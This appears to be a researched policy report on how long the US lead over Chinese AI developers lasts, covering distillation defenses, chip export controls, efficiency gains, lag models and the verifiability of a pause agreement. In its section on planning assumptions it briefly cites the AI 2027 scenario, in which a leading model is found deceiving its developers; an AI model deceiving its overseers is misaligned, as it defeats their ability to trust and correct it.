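*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning text before customers see it. The rewriting makes the text less useful for training and can also plant a watermark detectable in a model trained on the text.

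*How to catch a distilled model* tests a similar idea with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The hidden signature was clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When the student learned only from text, which is all a rival normally gets, the signature was much weaker and fell short of the test's own standard of proof.

### Proposed laws and sanctions

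Congress had not passed a law against distillation by mid-November 2026. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article from November 15, was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In October, members of both parties proposed a more modest bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on resisting distillation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson, 2026).

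The government could also act without a new law. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, which already include Zhipu AI. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October 15 the department had added no company for distillation. In November, the House committees recommended that the government penalize companies that extract capabilities illicitly.

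Fedasiuk argues that sanctions should punish fraud, not distillation itself. A broad ban would protect two or three leading American companies and hurt every other developer that learns from existing models. Sanctions would also do little to recover capabilities already in downloadable models.

### Has the lag grown?

Nobody has shown that these defenses have lengthened the lag, and it is too early to expect such evidence. Anthropic's strictest limits apply to accounts created after August 31, and the company announced its results on October 12. If a follower needs about three months to train a model and more time to test it, the first models weakened by the loss of data would appear in early 2027.

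The defenses may also leave followers with enough data to distill a model. If MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, cutting that by 90% to 99% would still leave 1 to 10 billion, and 4 billion were enough to distill R1. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning text, and copying a 2026 model's skill at long tasks probably takes more data than copying R1's mathematics. Followers could also switch to a less protected American model, which is why Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defenses. They could also learn from one another, since anyone can read the full reasoning of open-weight reasoning models such as R1.

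Withholding a model from general sale is a stronger defense, but in one early test it did not hold off the first follower for long. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers, so distillers had little chance to copy it, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about four and a half months later. Zhipu may have trained it on the outputs of weaker models on general sale or worked out much of the method itself.

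A better test would compare the lag across skills. If the defenses work, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind in long software tasks, where the accused companies concentrated their efforts, than in areas where they copied little. A longer lag in every skill could mean that the leaders had sped up.

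## Chip export controls and governance by computing power

Papers, code, weights and a rival model's answers can reach every follower at once, because copying them costs almost nothing. Any number of developers can use the same published training method, but a chip that is training one model can't train another at the same time, and someone has to manufacture, power and cool each chip. If methods spread instantly, compute is the main thing a leader can still withhold, and since 2022 the US government has tried to withhold it from China.

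Nobody can copy a chip, but a developer in Beijing can get around export controls by renting one in a foreign data center and using it over the internet, or by buying a smuggled one. How well the controls work depends largely on how much compute followers get in these ways.

### The compute gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The comparison leaves out richer Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so it overstates the gap with China as a whole.

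Most of this compute goes to experiments rather than to the training runs that produce finished models. To test an idea, a developer has to train one model with it and another without it, often at several sizes, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Most ideas fail, and a team that tests 200 of them, using 1% of a full run's compute on each, has used two full runs' worth of compute before it starts training the finished model.

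MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. In principle, free knowledge should remove much of the spending on experiments, since a follower that reads which ideas worked can skip the ones that failed.

Shared ideas also help the richest developers at least as much as the poorest. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that some methods help more as training runs grow, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and a new method makes compute go twice as far at the follower's scale but four times as far at the leader's. Both build better models, but the leader's effective compute advantage grows from tenfold to twentyfold.

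Scarcity can help developers by giving them a strong reason to try risky designs that save compute, while a leader whose training runs cost many times more has a reason to stick to proven methods. DeepSeek's efficient designs are the best-known result. But Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and the first reasoning models. Ho expects compute-rich companies to keep finding new methods at least as quickly as those with less compute.

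### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad restrictions on advanced chips for China on October 7, 2022. Nvidia, the main supplier, responded with slightly weaker chips that it could still sell in China. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, to train V3. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later and covered those chips. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended American control over goods that other countries make with American technology.

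The next rule, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the most ambitious. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

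In January 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's newest. The rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume shipped to American customers and required buyers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

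In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of the chips had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

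China's own government was by then a major obstacle. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports because it wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, while several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, covers rented compute. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered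 in China. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) estimates that this amount equals the compute of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

In early December 2026, the position was as follows.

| Route to compute | Position |
|---|---|
| Importing Nvidia's newest chips into China | Banned |
| Importing H200s into China | US license possible; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 17, and Beijing was limiting imports |
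| Renting more than about 750 H100s' worth in a foreign data center | Supplier needs a license; data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one |
| Shipping AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | License needed, except for customers with US headquarters |
| Using a Chinese-owned data center inside the United States from abroad | Legal |
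| Exporting the weights of a closed model | No special license; the new rule repealed the unenforced 2025 control |

The fifth row comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill on remote access. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expect that bill or a similar one to advance.

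### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The estimate comes from the firm's private data, but public trade records are consistent with it. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

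Much of that discrepancy has innocent explanations. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers sell for that much. The suspicious trade totals at least $11 billion in 2026. Banned chips, including Nvidia's B300, were also openly on sale in a Shenzhen market, according to the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation.

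Renting computing power abroad was legal until November and may have mattered as much. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes huge data centers in Malaysia as a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies. In quick response to the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newest chips in Indonesia.

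The third source is Chinese chips, above all Huawei's. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Huawei is now central to China's AI effort. Ho thinks China is too far behind in making AI chips to close the compute gap within two or three years, but has a better chance after that.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Critics argue that Chinese developers caught up while the controls were in force. When the first restrictions arrived in October 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. By July 2026, the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, the South China Morning Post, and in independent tests that month, Kimi K3 was months behind the frontier on most measures.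 Still, few dispute that the lag is much shorter than in 2022.

Defenders of the controls reply that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved if it could have bought as many chips as it liked. Ho found that the gap in training compute between the top American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. He guesses that the gap in total compute has barely changed, and that this is why the capability gap has held steady. If he is right, better methods and distillation helped China keep pace, but a lack of compute kept it from overtaking the United States. However, he has figures only for training individual models, not for companies' total compute, and his comparison cannot separate the effect of export controls from that of American companies' greater wealth.

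A sudden change in the supply of compute in November 2026 allows a more direct test. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that Zhipu AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute.

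Moonshot's warning implies a longer lag even if its engineers remain as skilled. Suppose each of its models arrives four months behind the frontier. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag reaches 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese developers would partly fill the longer gap with their own releases, so the country's lag would increase by less.

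Other reports were similarly gloomy:

- **Tencent** announced a delay to its next model, and **Alibaba** expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which cites a market analyst.
- **DeepSeek's** researchers estimated that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine. This estimate concerned a complete loss of distillation, not of chips.
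- **The wider industry** faced a "dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

These forecasts can't separate the two causes. One source told The Business Times that defenses against distillation were partly why GLM-5.5 was late. Losing distillation could also make the loss of chips worse, because distillation partly substitutes for compute. Conversely, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could weaken the chip controls.

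tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest dividing Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, people and data, and the other part comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. A lag of six months means one thing if Chinese developers could maintain it alone and another if it would double once the American help stopped. The new restrictions should show which is closer to the truth, though not before models trained under them come out in 2027.

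The rule may also give American companies more compute. The Business Times reported that renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less by late November, as Asian data centers looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. If American companies rent that capacity, they gain each hour of computing that their Chinese competitors lose.

### Why better algorithms help followers and leaders

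Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Pilz, Heim and Brown described two effects of increasing it. A given result becomes cheaper to achieve (the access effect), and developers can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and that everyone learns each improvement immediately. After *t* years, a result that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>*t*</sup>. It will need a tenth as many when 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 10, so

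*t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Meanwhile, a leader that still spends 10<sup>26</sup> operations gets a model that would take ten times as many today.

| Years from now | Operations needed for today's 10<sup>26</sup> result | What 10<sup>26</sup> operations will achieve, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2.1 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
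| 4.2 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

The threefold annual rate is only an illustration. At a twofold rate, the tenfold saving would take 3.3 years, and at a tenfold rate it would take one. Individual cases can be much faster, as when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's index score with about a twentieth of the compute.

The same formula gives the lag that a compute shortage should cause. A follower with one *k*th of the leader's compute, and the same methods, needs

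lag = ln *k* / ln *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth in how far its compute goes. For *k* = 10 and *g* = 3, the lag is 2.1 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the lag falls to one year. But the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute on any given date, so the lag has shrunk only because the whole field is moving faster.

Even if the follower also triples its supply of chips every year, *g* rises only to 9 and the lag is still about a year. Measured lags in 2026 were mostly four to eight months, shorter than a tenfold compute shortage implies. Several explanations are possible. Leaders use much of their compute to serve customers, and the strongest Chinese developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute. Distillation helps, and some followers may use compute more efficiently than the leaders do. Zhipu AI, for example, says a new design lets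 GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

### Legal thresholds

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and also counts the compute a developer uses to modify the model later. The unenforced American control on model weights also used 10<sup>26</sup>.

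Compute is a convenient basis for regulation because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. But efficiency gains keep changing what a given number of operations can do.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about twice the European threshold. DeepSeek-V2 had the same index score but took 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which equaled o1-preview on several tests, took 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A regulator would have needed to lower the threshold more than tenfold in just over a year to cover every model as capable as GPT-4.

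At the illustrative threefold rate, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to fall to 10<sup>25</sup> after 2.1 years to keep covering the same level of ability. That would bring in many more developers, most of them far from the frontier. An unchanged threshold would cover only models that use unusually large amounts of compute. This may suit a legislature worried mostly about new abilities, which usually appear in the largest models first. An unchanged threshold works badly for an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping a beginner make a weapon.

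The November chip rule has the same difficulty. It measures chips by total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million, so with 16-bit operations the Chinese customers of one data center can share

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

before the supplier needs a license. At 40% of top speed, 90 days of training would come to about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is more than DeepSeek-V2 took and about two-thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The rule would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough compute for a 2026 frontier model but not for one at GPT-4's level. If efficiency tripled every year and the limit stayed the same, the permitted cluster could do the work of 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of today's operations by early 2029.

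### Do small models catch up in the end?

Some researchers think a compute advantage matters less over time. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues argued that "meek" models, trained on a fixed budget, will eventually perform about as well as models trained on exponentially growing budgets. They reasoned that both benefit from better chips and algorithms and that performance has a ceiling, so the follower narrows the gap once the leader is near that ceiling.

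Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, including several of the same researchers, tested this mathematically and found that the answer depends on how people measure performance. Their definition compares two developers whose effective compute grows by different factors each year, *a* for the follower and a larger *b* for the leader. A measure *P* is meek if

*P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) → 0 as *t* grows

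where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute both start with. Otherwise it is "mighty", and the leader keeps an advantage forever. They prove two results:

- Any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, is meek.
- A measure without a ceiling is meek, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than ln(ln *C*). Squaring the compute adds just 0.7 to ln(ln *C*), so almost any measure that rises steadily with compute is mighty.

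An invented example illustrates both results. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Suppose shared progress multiplies everyone's effective compute by 4.5 each year, or about 90-fold in three years. A follower that spends the same amount every year would then halve its error rate every three years, while a leader that also increases its training compute 4.5-fold each year would halve its error rate every year and a half.

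| Year | Follower's accuracy | Leader's accuracy | Gap, points | Follower's mistakes for each of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 95% | 98.75% | 3.75 | 4 |
| 9 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 8 |
| 12 | 98.75% | 99.9% | 1.2 | 16 |

Both columns describe the same models, but the gap in accuracy grows, peaks and then closes, while the ratio of mistakes doubles every three years without limit.

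Which column matters depends on the use. A chess beginner loses as badly to a phone as to a supercomputer, so a cheap engine is good enough to beat people, even though the supercomputer would beat the phone. An engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours will eventually find little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, but an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep noticing a difference. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 0.25% wrong has the same chance on a task of about 277.

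The result is a proof about a simplified world, not evidence about existing companies. It assumes that the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially and that shared progress continues. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep their best methods secret, which would slow followers. As long as some progress reaches followers, they still eventually converge with the leader on meek measures. Secrecy, like chip controls, can delay this for a long time, and the gap may widen first.

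They conclude that chip controls only delay a rival where performance has a natural limit, provided the rival's effective compute keeps growing. Where performance has no such limit, controls can sustain a lasting gap.

### What controls can do when everyone knows the method

Chip controls could delay followers even if they learned every method on the day of its discovery. By the formula above, halving a follower's compute would add about eight months to its lag if each year it could do three times as much with the same compute as the year before (ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years), and less than four months if it could do nine times as much. To add two years at the slower rate, a government would have to cut the follower's compute to a ninth. Smuggling and renting compute make a cut that deep hard to achieve, so the controls would probably delay followers by months.

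Controls can also limit how much a follower does with a model it already has. A follower that learns how to build a model, or even downloads its weights, still needs chips to run it. Suppose one AI agent needs one chip, the leader has a million chips, and the follower has 100,000. With identical models, the leader can run ten times as many agents.

The scale of use matters most for tasks where more agents produce more results, such as attacking many targets at once or doing research. Frontier companies can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own AI research, which Ho treats as an unpredictable factor. In April 2026, he thought the gains were noticeable at most but would probably grow within a few years. If they do, the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

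Export controls do much less to prevent a single dangerous use. An attacker with a strong open-weight model needs few chips, and no export rule can recall weights already downloaded. Controls also can't keep a particular level of ability out of reach indefinitely, because the compute it requires keeps falling. A follower with enough chips for 10<sup>25</sup> operations can wait until shared efficiency gains bring that level within its reach.

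The controls also have drawbacks for the United States. SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones damage American interests. Nvidia gives up sales that reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, even under restrictive licenses. Critics also argue that the controls help Huawei by forcing Chinese companies to buy from it, which could eventually end China's dependence on American chips and make the controls ineffective.

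The H200 episode is the best test so far of this last objection, and it only partly supports the critics. When Washington allowed sales, Beijing blocked most of the chips to encourage domestic suppliers. China was evidently willing to accept a shortage of compute for the sake of independence, and it might have backed Huawei even without American pressure. But Beijing made that choice after more than three years of restrictions, from which it had learned how quickly Washington could cut off the supply.

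## How long a lead lasts: a model for planners

Lead time is how long a leader has before a follower reaches the same capability. The leader could use that time to make its models safer, protect them from theft or help defenders prepare for attacks. An agreement to slow down also depends on lead time, because each side needs enough time to respond if the other cheats.

### How much time planners assume

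Plans and scenarios assume very different American leads over China:

- **A few months.** In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about superhuman AI, the leading American company is only a few months ahead of its Chinese rival when its staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them. The company must either slow down or protect its lead.
- **Four to eight months.** The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that China would nevertheless need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It concludes that slowing down alone could buy the United States a year or so at most.
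- **Six months.** Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave this figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
- **12 to 24 months.** Anthropic expects a lead of this length in its optimistic scenario for 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. It assumes that Washington closes the loopholes in chip controls and cracks down on distillation.
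- **Two years.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this example in an interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested that a leader two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. He hoped that export controls would create the margin, but admitted that the plan might be futile.

People also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a slowdown but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as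 possible and negotiate with China. The group's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

Most of these figures are round numbers based on judgment. A simple model can show what a lead depends on and which estimates are consistent with each other.

### The follower equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. In a simplified version with constant speeds:

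follower's monthly progress = *b* + *d* × gap

Here *b* is what the follower gains by its own work, and *d* is the fraction of the gap that it closes by learning from the leader. Papers, distillation, hiring and gossip all contribute to *d*. The leader gains *a* points a month. When *a* is larger than *b*, the gap settles where the two sides advance equally fast:

gap = (*a* − *b*) / *d*

lag = gap / *a*

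If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, the gap settles at 6 points. At that gap, the follower gains 0.4 points a month by its own work and 0.6 by learning from the leader, which matches the leader's pace of 1. With a gap of 10 points, the follower would gain 1.4 a month and the gap would shrink. With a gap of 2, it would gain only 0.6 and the gap would grow.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *d* | Gap, points | Lag, months |
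|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge spreads twice as fast | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Follower does much less of its own research | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Both sides' own research runs twice as fast | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 |

In this model, faster diffusion shortens the lag proportionally. But the follower still trails whenever the leader's research is faster than its own. In the last row, the gap doubles although the lag stays the same.

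The lag also has an upper limit of 1/*d*, which is 10 months when *d* is 0.1. A widening gap gives the follower more to learn from, so it eventually moves at nearly the leader's speed, however fast that is.

### Why instant access doesn't remove the lag

Even a follower that learned everything immediately would need time to train a model, which Epoch AI puts at perhaps three months. The equation leaves out this time, so it predicts that the lag shrinks to zero as *d* grows.

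Adding that delay to the equation gives

lag = training time + (1 − *b*/*a*) / *d*

If training takes three months, a follower with perfect knowledge would still trail by three months. When the total lag is six months, learning accounts for the other three, and *d* must be 0.2. Doubling *d* then cuts the lag only to 4.5 months, because training still takes three.

A lead can last less than three months. Adding a skill to an existing model, as DeepSeek did with R1, takes less training, and using a leader's open weights takes none.

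### What happens if the leader slows down

A follower takes longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped than the lag suggests. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so it covers the last stretch mostly by its own work. In the simplified model, the time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *d* × gap / *b*) / *d*

In the starting case, the follower needs ln(2.5) / 0.1, or about nine months, to draw level with a stationary leader, compared with a lag of six months. If the follower does much less of its own research (*b* = 0.1), its lag is nine months, but it needs 23 months to draw level.

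The AI Futures Project estimates that China lags the United States by four to eight months but would need a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The two estimates are consistent because the project thinks China gets much of its progress from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and would lose that help if American progress stopped.

Two followers with the same lag can therefore leave a leader with very different amounts of time. Gan calculates this for followers that all start six months behind, using a fuller model in which research speeds up as compute grows:

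| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to catch up with a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 7.6 |
| 100%, with no learning from the leader | 4.4 |

For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that planners should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower would alone. In the starting case, if the leader halves its pace to 0.5, the gap shrinks toward 1 point and the lag toward two months. If it slows to 0.3, below the follower's solo pace of 0.4, it loses its lead after about 20 months. In Gan's version, the follower does little of its own research, so the leader could stay ahead by using 0.86% of its compute to improve its models, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to react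 to a surprise.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late, when models are most dangerous but can also help most with safety research. In Gan's simulations, however, two rules that slow the leader late in development make a global catastrophe more likely. A monthly limit on risk raises the chance from 80% to 97%, and a ban on using the newest models for AI research raises it to 87%. The follower keeps racing, does less safety work and catches up just when models are most dangerous. Cutting the leader's research throughout, while using a quarter of its compute for safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

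The percentages mean little, because Gan built the simulation around an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader runs at full speed. Gan also assumed that the danger ends when either country reaches AI that outperforms top experts. If the danger continues past that point, the chance of catastrophe is at least 86% under all of these policies. But the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for current proposals. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones, a milder version of one of the two rules that backfired.

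Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That could use up most of a four- to eight-month lead if China kept its pace, although China would probably slow down somewhat with less to copy. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland calculates that keeping it up throughout would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

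### If AI speeds up AI research

The follower equation assumes constant speeds, but AI progress sped up in 2026. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping build its successors.

Good evidence for this comes from outside his company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

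OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The effect on the lag depends on who gets the help.

| What AI doubles | *a* | *b* | *d* | Gap, points | Lag, months |
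|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader's research speed | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 8 |
| Both sides' research speed | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 |
| Both sides' research speed and the follower's rate of learning | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 3 |

The leader probably benefits first from AI help with research, because that help is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that the American compute advantage will increasingly become a research advantage as AI does more of the work. Parrack notes that doubling the number of researchers, human or AI, less than doubles the speed of research, and estimates that a company with 3.5 times its rival's compute may work about 1.9 times as fast.

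Followers will get similar help later by running open-weight models or renting access to closed ones. AI may also make copying easier. An agent that can turn a published method into working code would help most in companies short of engineers, so *d* could rise as well. Nobody has measured whether that effect is large enough to offset the leader's advantage.

Published lags could mislead planners while the leader is speeding up, because a shrinking lag can be an early sign that the leader is pulling away. If the leader's research doubles in speed and the follower's does not, the gap grows from 6 points to about 10 over the next five months, but the lag falls from six months to five. The lag falls because the follower learns faster from a leader that is further ahead, and because it is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old, slower pace. The lag later climbs toward eight months.

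Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leader keeps each new model in-house for three months and followers learn only from released models, the lag grows by three months. In the starting case, the follower would trail the best existing model by nine months, while comparisons of released models would still show a six-month gap.

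Some knowledge of unreleased models leaks through staff and gossip, so the true addition is smaller. Theft could also end the lead at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal weights or algorithms overnight, and argues that slowing down would give companies time to improve their security.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan's main conclusion is that if the United States and China agreed to stop improving their models but continue safety research, the gap between them would stay the same while the time to react to cheating shrank. Both countries would keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed work later in the pause would catch up sooner. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, catching up would take 12 months if the follower resumed work at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after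 two.

A shorter warning time calls for more inspection, and each country will pay only so much for that. Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

The argument then has three steps:

1. **Inspectors must make cheating unattractive.** If they would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the country has *w* months of warning, cheating doesn't pay as long as *m* × *w* is at least ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.38.
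2. **Inspection must be worth its cost.** Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 − 1.0). Gan sets the cost of inspection at 27 × *m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056.
3. **The warning time must be long enough.** Both conditions hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

At the start of the pause, an inspection system would need only about a 32% chance of detecting a secret program in time to deter cheating, because the gain from cheating isn't much larger than the gain from cooperating.

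Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries do equal safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. If compute doubles every three months, it lasts only 10.9 months. All of these are well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes.

A closely matched rival would catch up sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. Between countries with equally capable models, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a cheater needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Policies that widen the gap, such as chip controls, might make an agreement easier to keep, but they could also make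 China less willing to sign one.

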